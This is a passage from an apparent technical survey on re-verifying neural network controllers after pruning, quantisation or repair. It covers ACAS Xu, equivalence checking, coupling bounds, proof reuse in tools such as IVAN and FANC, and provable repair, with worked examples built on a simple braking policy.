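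This guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the program rounds the actual state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original HCAS and VCAS tables interpolate between points. The combined system can therefore match the table at every grid point and still issue a different advisory between them.

The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X table. But the simplified HCAS table has only 40 × 53,792 points, about 2.15 million, so storing a one-byte advisory for each point would take about 2 MiB without a network. The same calculation gives about 35 MiB for VCAS. They estimate that a better file format should reduce the VCAS system to around 20 MiB. Networks may be more worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu, which has over a billion states in place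 of each set of 53,792 points, but the published sizes do not yet show this.

Boniol and colleagues convert each table without approximation into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the state's grid position. When two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This removes much repetition because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The compiled diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. Most of the table is scores, though, and the advisories alone would need about 90 MB at one byte each.

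Boniol and colleagues checked the resulting program against every table entry and found no differences. A property proved for all entries of the table therefore also holds for the program on the grid. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

### Errors in the table itself

A system that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. The clearest evidence that such tables contain mistakes comes from ACAS Xa, the version for manned aircraft, whose advisories are vertical. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) derives a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advisory will avoid a collision if both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course. The paper proves these regions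 correct with a theorem prover and compares them with the table at about 649 billion points.

Assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table's advisory was outside its safe region at 2.3% of the points, although a better one was available. In one example, the ownship is climbing and would safely cross the altitude of a descending intruder. The system advises it not to climb, it levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The developers traced this to inaccurate timing estimates in the table and began to correct them.

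Jeannin and colleagues count an advisory as unsafe if following it indefinitely could lead to a collision, even when the real system would have changed it in time, so the 2.3% is not a collision rate. They analysed one development version of ACAS Xa, so the figure cannot be applied to ACAS Xu.

Boniol and colleagues tested the five ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that the developers of Reluplex, an early neural network verifier, had proposed and proved for some of the 45 networks. Four of the ten properties fail in at least one table. Because the earlier proofs covered only some of the networks, these failures do not necessarily mean that a network and the table disagree in the same state. A failure is not necessarily dangerous either, since researchers wrote the properties to describe sensible behaviour and the table may have a good reason to depart from them. Anyone certifying a copy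 still has to decide whether it should match the table or satisfy the properties, because it cannot always do both.

### Verifying the copy and running the copy

The ACAS Xu networks were smaller than the table but harder to analyse. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used a decision tree as the copy because it is easier to analyse. Their method, VIPER, trains the tree to imitate a neural network. This is a form of distillation, which means training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one. They then verify the tree and use it as the controller instead of the network.

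VIPER starts by recording the states that the network visits and the actions it takes, and trains a tree on them. The tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visited, so VIPER runs the tree, labels the new states with the actions that the network would have taken, adds them to the data and trains another tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER samples each state in proportion to

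V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from state s, and the second term is the expected total if it first takes the worst possible action. A state where one wrong move loses the game gets a large weight. This keeps the trees small. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for an earlier method that treated all mistakes alike.

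Bastani and colleagues attempted a closed-loop proof for a simpler game, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play. The network and a 31-node tree each had a perfect score in 50 test games. To prove that the tree never loses, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball is then back in the set of permitted starts, so the same argument applies for as long as the game lasts.

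The proof for the tree failed because, when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though Bastani and colleagues add that it may have other failures, which they could not rule out. Even a complete proof that the network never loses would not have ruled out the tree's mistake, because a guarantee covers only the version that was checked, whether that is the original or the copy.

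Distillation can also pass on a fault. In another experiment, Bastani and colleagues wanted a stable CartPole controller, meaning one that would return the system to its target state after a small disturbance. The network kept the pole up in every test but was not stable, and neither was the tree trained on it. They could prove stability only after training a new tree on a different controller designed for stability.

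They repaired the ball game in two ways. The first repair added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problem region. The second left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle by one unit. They ran the verifier again after each change, and it proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The second proof depends on the longer paddle, because the same tree can still miss the ball with the original one.

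## Proving that the modified network behaves like the original

After modifying a verified network, an engineer can try to prove that the new network behaves like the original instead of proving the safety property again. If the two networks always choose the same action, every requirement on that action that holds for the original also holds for the modified network, including requirements nobody has written down yet. But compression nearly always changes some of a network's outputs, so the engineer first has to decide which differences are acceptable.

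### Two definitions of equivalence

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives two common definitions of equivalence. Here, f is the original network, f′ is the modified one, and X is the region of inputs that matters.

- The networks are ε-equivalent on X if, for every input in X, each output of f′ is within ε of the same output of f.
- They are Top-1 equivalent on X if, for every input in X, the same action has the highest score in both.

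ε-equivalence suits a network whose output is a command, such as a steering angle. Top-1 equivalence suits a policy that scores several actions and takes the best. Neither implies the other. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which action is chosen, but the two networks are then not ε-equivalent for any ε below 10. If two actions score 0.501 and 0.499, changing each score by 0.002 can swap their order. Near-ties like this are common in ACAS Xu, which is why a network that reproduced the table's scores fairly closely still got many of its turns wrong.

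### When a small change cannot alter the action

A large enough margin rules out such a swap. Let a be the action that the original network chooses, b any rival, and m the margin, f_a − f_b or more for every rival. If no score moves by more than ε, the worst case is that a loses ε and b gains ε:

f′_a − f′_b ≥ (f_a − ε) − (f_b + ε) ≥ m − 2ε

where m is the smallest of these gaps. The action therefore stays the same whenever the margin exceeds 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves the underlying inequality and uses it in the opposite direction, to transfer a guarantee from a small pruned network to the full-size one.

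In the braking example, the rival score is fixed at 0.75, so a margin greater than ε is enough. Rounding the weight 0.9 to 0.89 changes the braking score by 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. The margin is at least 0.02 throughout the region, so the car still brakes wherever it should, and nobody has to run the verifier again. Pruning the weight on speed removes 0.1z from the score, a change of up to 0.1, which is five times the guaranteed margin. The argument therefore fails, and in this case the property fails too.

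The argument can also fail when the property holds, if our bound on the change in score is too loose. Rounding both weights to eighths lowers the first by 0.025 and raises the second by 0.025. If we add the two errors, the score could change by up to 0.05, which is more than the margin. But the errors partly cancel, since the new score minus the old one is 0.025(z − x). In the specified region this difference lies between −0.0125 and 0.005, so the score never falls by as much as 0.02 and the margin argument works.

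### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting is the obvious method, but it can greatly overestimate how much the output changes. In the specified region, the original braking score lies between 0.77 and 1, and the score from the version rounded to eighths lies between 0.7625 and 1. Subtracting these ranges allows the score to fall by as much as 0.2375, which is 19 times the true maximum. The bound is so loose because the method ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input, and so compares the original's score for one obstacle with the rounded network's score for another.

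Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested whether existing verifiers could prove that a network is equivalent to itself. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly could not have succeeded with any amount of time. Their own tool, ReluDiff, needed less than a second. It uses differential verification, which analyzes both networks together and directly bounds the difference between corresponding units. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 equivalence properties, and no other tool proved more than 413.

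VeryDiff, a newer tool that Teuber, Kern and colleagues present in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, works on the same principle. At every layer it keeps three sets: the possible values in the original network, those in the modified network, and the possible differences between the two. Each set is a zonotope, the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. The set of differences contains only zero at the start, because both networks receive the same input.

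Suppose that the values u enter a layer of the original network and v enter the same layer of the modified one. If the layers have weights W and W′ and constant terms c and c′, the difference after the weighted sums is

(Wu + c) − (W′v + c′) = W(u − v) + (W − W′)v + (c − c′)

The term W(u − v) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the rest comes from the change to this layer. When the weights have changed only slightly, the result can stay small even if u and v range widely.

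The ReLU step is harder. Over a given region, a unit's input may be always positive, always negative or a mix of both, so a pair of corresponding units has nine possible combinations. In six of them, VeryDiff can compute the new difference directly from the sets it already has, but in the other three it has to approximate. The approximation can still be fairly tight, because the difference after a ReLU always lies between zero and the difference before it. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region, as other verifiers do.

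*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The second unit's input can have either sign, so the verifier needs an error term of up to 0.5 in either direction. When the network is compared with an identical copy, each gets its own error term, and subtracting the two results gives a possible difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Tracking the difference directly gives exactly 0. Athavale and colleagues also adapted the method to compare one network's answers to two slightly different inputs, such as an exact sensor reading and a noisy one.

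Quantisation needs extra work because the chip rounds the values passed between layers as well as the weights. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extends differential verification to this case. In the paper's small example network, the largest error in a chosen region was 0.044 with only the weights quantised and 0.067 with everything quantised, so analysing the weights alone would have understated the error. If QEBVerif's layer-by-layer bound is inconclusive, it passes the problem to an exact optimiser, which can settle any case given enough time.

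For classifiers, however, QEBVerif bounds only the change in the highest score. This is enough for the braking car, where the other score is fixed. A policy that scores several actions needs bounds on the other scores too, because one of them might rise by more than the highest score falls.

### Near-ties and the confidence-based alternative

Tight difference bounds make ε-equivalence much easier to prove, but Teuber and colleagues found that they do not help with Top-1 equivalence. On one set of pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence in 885 cases with difference tracking and 895 without it. On another set, it proved 1,401 cases with tracking and 1,433 without. The tracking took time that VeryDiff could otherwise have spent splitting the input region more finely.

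A proof of Top-1 equivalence has to cover every input for which the original network scores a above b, however slightly, so the margin between them can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the difference bound allows that margin to shrink by even 0.001, the modified network might score b higher on some of those inputs. A tighter bound would help only if it ruled out any shrinkage.

Proving that two ReLU networks are Top-1 equivalent is co-NP-complete, because finding an input on which they disagree is NP-complete. Proving ε-equivalence is also co-NP-complete. This worst-case limit applies to any method, so an engineer who compares two networks relies on their similarity to make the particular problem manageable.

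On a large region, Top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway. Pruning almost always shifts the boundary between two actions a little, and inputs close to the boundary then get a different action. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same action only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here means the softmax value, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

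confidence in a = exp(f_a) / Σⱼ exp(f_j)

If the confidence in a is at least δ, every rival has at most 1 − δ. The ratio between the two is exp(f_a − f_b), so

f_a − f_b ≥ ln( δ / (1 − δ) )

A confidence threshold therefore implies a minimum margin. For δ = 0.9 the margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, so a modification that moves each score by less than 1.09 cannot change any decision in which the original was at least 90% confident. Difference bounds are useful again because they can be compared with this positive margin. A control policy whose scores do not represent probabilities could use a minimum margin directly.

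The guarantee leaves out every state in which the original policy was unsure. In a collision-avoidance system with many near-ties, these could include a large share of the states in which it has to turn. The method also relies on the original network's confidence being meaningful. Teuber and colleagues accept this, arguing that users already trust the original.

### How often pruned networks pass

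Difference tracking has helped most with ε-equivalence. On pruned digit classifiers, with a tolerance of 1.0 on each score, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases with difference tracking and 23 without it. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175.

For the confidence-based property, Teuber and colleagues trained small networks to classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such networks might eventually run in the collider's first data filter, where small size is especially valuable because the filter has to discard most events in real time. The team produced 40 modified versions by pruning 10–50% of the units and training the networks a little further. They tested each version with eight confidence thresholds and five sizes of input region, for 1,600 cases in all.

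VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of more than 300. Both tools ran on a single processor thread.

Difference tracking accounts for little of the increase from 18 to 77, because VeryDiff proved 73 cases without it. Here it mainly made VeryDiff faster, by a factor of up to 677 at a threshold of 99%. In one case, VeryDiff with tracking proved equivalence at 90% confidence in five minutes; without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten. The benefit shrank as the threshold approached 100%, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than with two. In a separate experiment on rice classifiers, it also declined as the weights of the two networks grew further apart.

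The more important result for an engineer is probably that 1,427 of the 1,600 cases had a counterexample, an input on which the original network was confident enough and the pruned one gave a different answer. Seventeen of the 40 pruned networks had lost at least 18 percentage points of accuracy, but they account for only 680 cases. The other 23 networks, whose accuracy had fallen by about one point at most, must therefore have had counterexamples in at least 747 cases, or 81% of their total. Nearly unchanged accuracy is thus very poor evidence that a pruned network still gives the same answers, even where the original was confident.

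### Keeping a guarantee about whole runs

An equivalence proof can also preserve a closed-loop guarantee if it shows that the modified policy chooses the same action as the verified one in every state reachable under the verified policy. Both policies start in the same state and take the same action there, so the probabilities for the next state are the same. Any next state is also reachable under the verified policy, so the two again take the same action. By induction, they produce the same Markov chain, and every probability that a model checker computed for the verified policy applies exactly to the modified one.

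The modified policy's actions in unreachable states don't affect the result, so it only has to match the original in the reachable ones. This condition is much easier to meet than full equivalence, and checking it can take little computation. For a small environment, the model checker has already listed the reachable states, so an engineer can run the modified network once on each of them and compare its actions with the original's. If they all match, the engineer doesn't need to rebuild the chain as VERINTER does.

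In a continuous environment, a verifier can instead prove Top-1 equivalence on the enlarged sets of states from the original safety proof. These sets can include states that no real run would enter, so a harmless disagreement in one of them can make the proof fail. If the policy outputs a steering angle or a force, even a tiny change in that output may put the next state just outside the original sets, and the difference can grow from step to step. An engineer then has to include the allowed output difference, ε, when calculating the reachable sets and check safety again.

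The reachable set also depends on the model used to compute it. If the model leaves out gusts of wind, a real gust may push an aircraft into a state outside that set. The verified policy had no guarantee there either, but it may have learned to recover during training. Pruning could have removed that ability without changing the policy's behavior in any reachable state.

### How small disagreements add up

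When the policies disagree in a few reachable states, we can still limit the damage if runs rarely enter those states. Let d be an upper limit on the chance that the next state is one where the policies choose differently, whatever has happened in the run so far. The same limit must apply to the starting state. Now imagine running both policies side by side with the same random numbers deciding what the environment does. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The chance of getting through one step without a disagreement is at least 1 − d, so the chance of getting through H steps is at least (1 − d)^H. A run without disagreements has the same outcome under both policies. The probability of a violation within H steps can therefore change by at most

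1 − (1 − d)^H

which is never more than H × d. With d = 0.001 and H = 200, the limit is about 0.18. If a model checker had put the verified policy's risk at 1%, all that we could say about the modified policy is that its risk is at most about 19%.

| Chance of disagreement per step (d) | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
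| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

This way of pairing up runs is called a coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses one to bound how much a training update can change a policy's performance. Its policies choose actions at random, so d can be the probability that they pick different actions in a given state. Two deterministic policies either agree in a given state or do not, so the randomness has to come from the environment.

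Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same limit for Markov chains in general. It applies to any property of H-step runs, and it is the best possible without further information. To see why, suppose that the verified policy never crashes, that each step has exactly probability d of entering a disagreement state, and that the modified policy's action there always causes a crash. The modified policy then crashes within H steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − d)^H.

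Most disagreements do much less harm. A taxi that takes a different street may still complete its job. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds of this kind approach 1 exponentially fast as the time grows, while the real difference is usually much smaller. For example, the compressed ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues disagreed with the table in 2.07% of states. If that were also the limit per step, the bound on the difference in collision probability would be about 0.7 for a one-minute encounter with 60 advisories. In simulation, the difference was less than 0.0001. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, so the engineer has to analyse the network itself.

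The 2.07% would not be a valid value of d in any case, because it is an average over table entries that an aircraft does not visit equally often. A landing drone, for example, passes through the last metre above the pad on every flight, even if that metre makes up only 0.1% of the states in its model. A modified policy that differs from the original only in that metre would disagree with it on every flight, although the average disagreement would be just 0.1%.

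The same problem affects guarantees that cover only a share of inputs. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) certify that a compressed network's output stays within ε of the original's on at least a stated fraction of the input region. They argue that a worst-case proof is often too strict, because one rare input can make it fail, and that it does not distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. This argument is reasonable when choosing between compressed classifiers. For a controller, though, the fraction would have to reflect how often the system visits each state, and volume within the input region is a poor substitute for visit frequency.

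An average disagreement rate is more useful if it is taken over the verified policy's own runs. The modified policy visits the same states until the first disagreement, so the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H times that average. A rate of 0.001 over 200 steps gives a limit of 0.2, only slightly worse than before. If the rate comes from simulation, the result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

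For runs without a fixed length, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) discusses a limit based on the average length. If the two systems differ in probability by at most d at each step and agree on which states are permanently safe, the probability of ever reaching a violation changes by at most d times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches one or enters a state from which none is possible. If missions last 50 steps on average and d is 0.001, the limit is 0.05, even though a few missions may last much longer. Without a condition of this kind, there may be no useful limit. The paper gives an example of two systems that differ by an arbitrarily small probability at each step, yet one eventually reaches a given state with certainty and the other never does.

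In a finite model, an engineer can avoid most of this pessimism by marking the states where the policies disagree and using the model checker to compute the probability that the verified policy reaches any of them within H steps. The violation probability can change by at most this probability. The calculation uses the existing chain, so the engineer doesn't need to explore new states that the modified policy might enter. If the probability is too high, the modified policy needs its own analysis, which may be able to reuse parts of the earlier proof.

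## Re-verifying a changed network by reusing the earlier proof

If two networks differ too much for an equivalence argument, an engineer has to prove the property again for the modified one. The second proof can be much quicker than the first because the verifier can reuse the way the first proof divided the problem into cases. Verifiers spend most of their time making this division and bounding the output in each case. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) reports that these steps took up to 99.4% of the running time in its experiments. A division that worked for the original network often works for a slightly altered one, but the verifier still has to check every case with the new weights.

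### Branch and bound as a tree of cases

Wei and Liu give a small example of branch and bound. A network with one hidden layer takes an input between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. The verifier pushes the lowest and highest possible values through each layer and finds that the output lies between 0 and 13. Because 13 exceeds the limit of 12, this result is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the input range at −1. For inputs from −5 to −1 the output lies between 2 and 10, and for inputs from −1 to 3 it lies between 0 and 5. Both ranges are within the limits, so the property holds.

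These steps form a tree, with the original question as its root and the two halves as its leaves. Harder problems need more splits. The verifier stops when it has proved the property for every leaf or found an input that violates it.

Images have too many pixels to split this way, so verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, with one case where it is on and one where it is off. They choose the ReLU by a rule of thumb, and a bad choice creates two problems that are hardly easier than the original.

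### Starting from the old tree

Ugare and colleagues built their tool IVAN on the observation that verifying a network and verifying its quantised version tend to produce similar trees. In their worked example, the network has four ReLUs and its output must be at least −14. Verifying the original network takes four splits and produces a tree of nine nodes, each needing one bounding calculation. A verifier that starts afresh on a version with slightly different weights builds the same tree and does another nine calculations. If it starts from the five leaves of the old tree, it needs only five.

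IVAN also prunes the tree. For every split, it looks up how much the lower bound improved in each of the two cases. If the smaller improvement is below a threshold, IVAN removes the split and keeps only one of the two branches below it. In the example, the first split had barely improved the lower bound. Without it, the tree has three leaves, so three calculations are enough to verify the new network.

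Reusing the tree is sound because its leaves cover every possible input whatever the weights are, since any input either switches a given unit on or leaves it off. If the new network passes at every leaf, the property holds. If a leaf is inconclusive, IVAN splits it further. A poorly chosen tree therefore wastes time but cannot make an unsafe network pass. The two networks need the same architecture because the tree refers to particular units. The tree still works after weights are rounded or set to zero, but a smaller copy of the network would need a new one.

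The table gives IVAN's speed relative to a fresh verification, so values below 1 mean that reuse made the check slower.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Every weight changed randomly by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Colour images, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
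| Colour images, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Colour images, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

Hard cases accounted for most of the time saved. In the best one, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy cases often became slightly slower, but this hardly matters because they take so little time. Without pruning, reusing the old tree was slower than starting afresh on the 8-bit version of the wider colour-image network.

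The random changes were meant as a stress test. According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% change alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. At 10%, reusing the old tree hindered re-verification for four of the five networks.

For changes to the last layer alone, they also prove when the old tree is certain to be enough. The size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) must be at most

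|LB| / ( ‖C‖ · η )

where LB is the lowest bound found at any leaf, C lists the coefficients that the property applies to the outputs, and η is the largest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. The braking policy has only one layer, so this vector is (x, z), with a length of at most √2. The lowest bound is the margin of 0.02 and C is 1, which gives a limit of about 0.014. Rounding 0.9 to 0.89 is within it.

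The ACAS Xu result is encouraging and the most relevant one for control policies, but it concerns only single-step properties. An engineer who re-verifies those in a tenth of the time still has to redo any closed-loop analysis.

### Carrying over bounds from inside the network

IVAN works with complete verifiers, which are slow on large networks. Faster, incomplete verifiers push a set of possible values through the network once, layer by layer, and leave no tree to reuse. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates that these verifiers can reuse instead, to answer several questions about the same network faster. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended templates to modified networks with a tool called FANC.

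A template gives a range of values for each unit in one of the network's middle layers. These ranges form a box, and the remaining layers give the right answer from any point inside it. In one small example, the box allows values from 0.5 to 3.5 for the first unit and from −2 to 1 for the second. One set of inputs produces values from 1.5 to 2.5 for the first unit and from −2 to −1 for the second. These fit inside the box, so the verifier can skip the later layers.

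Templates are useful when a verifier has many similar checks to run. For example, to show that no change to a 2 × 2 patch can make a digit classifier misclassify an image, a verifier has to check 729 patch positions per image, and a few template boxes may cover most of them.

A change to the weights can invalidate a template in two ways. The earlier layers may now produce values outside the box, and the later layers may no longer give the right answer from every point inside it. To handle the first problem, FANC runs the original image through the modified network, which takes little time, and stretches the box to include a small region around the result. It then checks for the second problem by running the verifier on the modified network's later layers, starting from the whole stretched box, and discards the box if the check fails. Any question that does not fit a surviving box gets the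 full analysis, so FANC proves at least as much as the verifier it uses.

The second check is essential. For the two digit classifiers, 75–85% of the adjusted templates passed it. For one colour-image classifier, 54% passed with 16-bit weights and 28% with 8-bit weights. A template that fails the check may still be safe, but its safety is unproven.

Excluding the time spent making the templates, the median speed-up was 1.55 for quantised networks and 1.48 for pruned ones. With that time included, verifying an original network and one quantised version together was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as without templates. On the fully connected digit classifier, the speed-up dropped abruptly when more than 60% of the weights were removed. FANC was about 2.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch with up to 60% removed, 1.09 times as fast at 70%, and slightly slower at 80% and 90%.

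The quantised networks in these tests stored their weights in fewer bits but converted them back to floating-point numbers before calculating. The proofs therefore do not cover a chip that also truncates the values between layers.

### When templates do not help

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains why templates work well on some networks and not at all on others. The explanation depends on which units are stable. A unit is stable over a set of inputs if the value entering its ReLU never changes sign. The verifier can treat a stable unit exactly but must approximate an unstable one, and the approximation errors grow from layer to layer.

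A box that contains a question's values is at least as wide for every unit, so any unit that is unstable in the question is also unstable in the box. If one question leaves units 1 to 10 unstable and another leaves units 11 to 20 unstable, a box that covers both has at least 20 unstable units. When many questions each leave different units unstable, a box wide enough for all of them may be too imprecise for the verifier to prove anything about it. Making more boxes doesn't solve this well, because creating and searching them takes time.

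Das and colleagues measure this by counting the units that remain stable across most of the questions. There are usually few of them in the first layer and more in later ones, so later templates cover more questions. But a later template also leaves less work to skip. Their model of the speed-up is

1 / ( 1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L )

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of questions that fit, and the overhead is the time spent making and searching templates as a fraction of ordinary checking time. In a seven-layer network, a template after layer 2 that covers 60% of questions saves 43% of the work. A template after layer 5 saves at most 29%, even if every question fits.

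They tested the standard approach, with one template at each of two fixed layers, in 48 combinations of network, verifier and question generator. It was up to 1.91 times as fast as using no templates, but in 19 combinations it was slower, by as much as 14%. The best results came from networks with certified training, which optimises a network's provable robustness along with its accuracy. On ordinarily trained colour-image classifiers, no question fitted a template. Stability does not fully explain these differences, since some of these classifiers had many jointly stable units in their early layers and still gained nothing.

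Some of the failures came from a poor choice of layer. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tests templates on 200 sample questions per image, keeps the layers that should save time, and switches templates off if none do. For one digit classifier, the fixed layers covered 0.5% of questions and slowed the check by 9%, while the layers FastCert chose covered 89% and made the check 17% faster. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed approach, and where templates didn't help, it slowed the check by only 1.6%.

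All of these tests shared templates between questions about one unchanged network. When the weights change, the templates must also pass FANC's extra check, so the limits are probably at least as strict. FANC's own results may also overstate the benefit, because all its networks had the same kind of certified training that gave Das and colleagues their largest speed-ups. A control policy trained only for reward would probably benefit less.

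### Learned conflicts, which require a fixed network

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, also reuse earlier verification results, but for new queries about an unchanged network. When their verifier finds that no input can both produce a particular combination of active and inactive units and violate the property, it records that combination as a conflict. The conflict still holds if the next query covers a smaller region of inputs, so the verifier can skip every case that contains that combination.

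One use is finding the largest disturbance that a classifier can withstand, which requires repeating a verification query for many disturbance sizes. Conflicts found at a larger size remain valid for every smaller one, and reusing them cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds on a digit classifier. In a second test, the queries came from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft-docking controller, and the verifier halved the input region whenever it ran out of time. Reuse cut the average time in that test from 84 to 44 seconds.

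Reusing these conflicts for a network with different weights would be unsafe. Suppose one unit is active when x exceeds 0.85 and another when x is below 0.8. They can never be active together, so the verifier records a conflict. Retraining then moves the second threshold to 0.9. Both units are now active for x between 0.85 and 0.9, but a verifier that kept the old conflict would skip those inputs and could miss a failure there. An outdated IVAN tree does not cause inputs to be skipped, because it only determines the order of the work.

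### Networks that change during use

Developers of self-driving cars keep fine-tuning their networks after verifying them, as *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* points out. Wei and Liu consider a network that changes much faster. It predicts a person's movements and adjusts its weights after every time step. At each step, before anything uses the prediction, the verifier must confirm that the predicted speeds and accelerations are within a plausible range.

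Their first method keeps the previous step's division into cases and recomputes the bounds. The second verifies a whole range of weights in advance. If each weight of the braking policy may differ from its original value by up to 0.01, the lowest score in the specified region is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.757. This is above 0.75, so every policy in the range brakes where it should. The original proof therefore still applies after a change, and the engineer only has to confirm that the new weights lie within the range. If the weights could differ by up to 0.02, the lowest score would be 0.744 and the proof would fail.

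On the movement predictor, a fresh verification took 11.6 seconds per step. Keeping the old cases reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding a range of weights reduced it to 0.43. When only the last layer changed, the verifier could also store its results for the earlier layers, and the time fell to 0.12 seconds.

These savings are large, but the verifier could confirm the property for only about 93–94% of the input region, whether it reused the earlier proof or started afresh. Wei and Liu's rule requires the property to hold over the whole region before each use, so the predictor would not have been ready to run.

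### Deciding in advance which changes need a new check

Regulators have begun to write such rules for products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised for AI-enabled software in December 2024, lets the manufacturer seek authorisation for planned changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and each change passes the plan's tests. An engineering team could write a similar list of changes to a verified policy and the verification each one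 requires. Rounding to 8 bits requires a new proof on the rounded network, for which the old tree is a good starting point, while a new architecture requires verification from scratch.

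## Patching a network: what a provable repair proves

Pruning and rounding are usually meant to preserve a policy's behaviour, whereas a repair is meant to change it. An engineer finds inputs on which a trained network violates its specification, then alters the network until it complies on those inputs, ideally without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Retraining on the faulty inputs may work, but it doesn't guarantee that the old faults disappear or that no new ones appear. Several newer methods prove that the repaired network meets the specification, but only on the inputs listed for repair. The same repair can also break a property proved earlier.

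### Repairing the braking policy

Suppose an engineer now requires the braking policy, 0.9x + 0.1z with a threshold of 0.75, to brake whenever x is at least 0.8 and z is at least 0.2. The lowest score in that region is 0.74, at x = 0.8, z = 0.2, which is below the threshold. To three decimal places, the smallest change to a single weight that fixes this is raising the first from 0.9 to 0.913. The lowest score is then 0.7504, so the new property holds.

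The engineer may also have proved that the car never brakes when x is 0.72 or less, to rule out false alarms. With the old weights, the highest score in that region was 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.748, just under the threshold. The repair did what the engineer asked with almost the smallest possible change, but it raised that score to 0.757, so the earlier property no longer holds and the car brakes for obstacles it should ignore.

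Writing down both requirements avoids this. With weights w and v, they are

0.8w + 0.2v > 0.75 and 0.72w + v ≤ 0.75

and w = 0.915, v = 0.091 satisfies both. Finding the smallest change that meets a list of linear inequalities is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly.

In a network with ReLUs, the output does not depend linearly on the weights. Changing a weight alters both the value a unit passes on and the inputs at which the unit switches on. Repairing even a single layer exactly is NP-hard. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that an earlier exact method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network in a few days.

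### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur get round this by letting one copy of the network decide which units are on and another compute the output. In one of their examples, the network has a single input x. Its output is −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for x between 1 and 2, where another unit switches on. The specification requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The repair has four steps:

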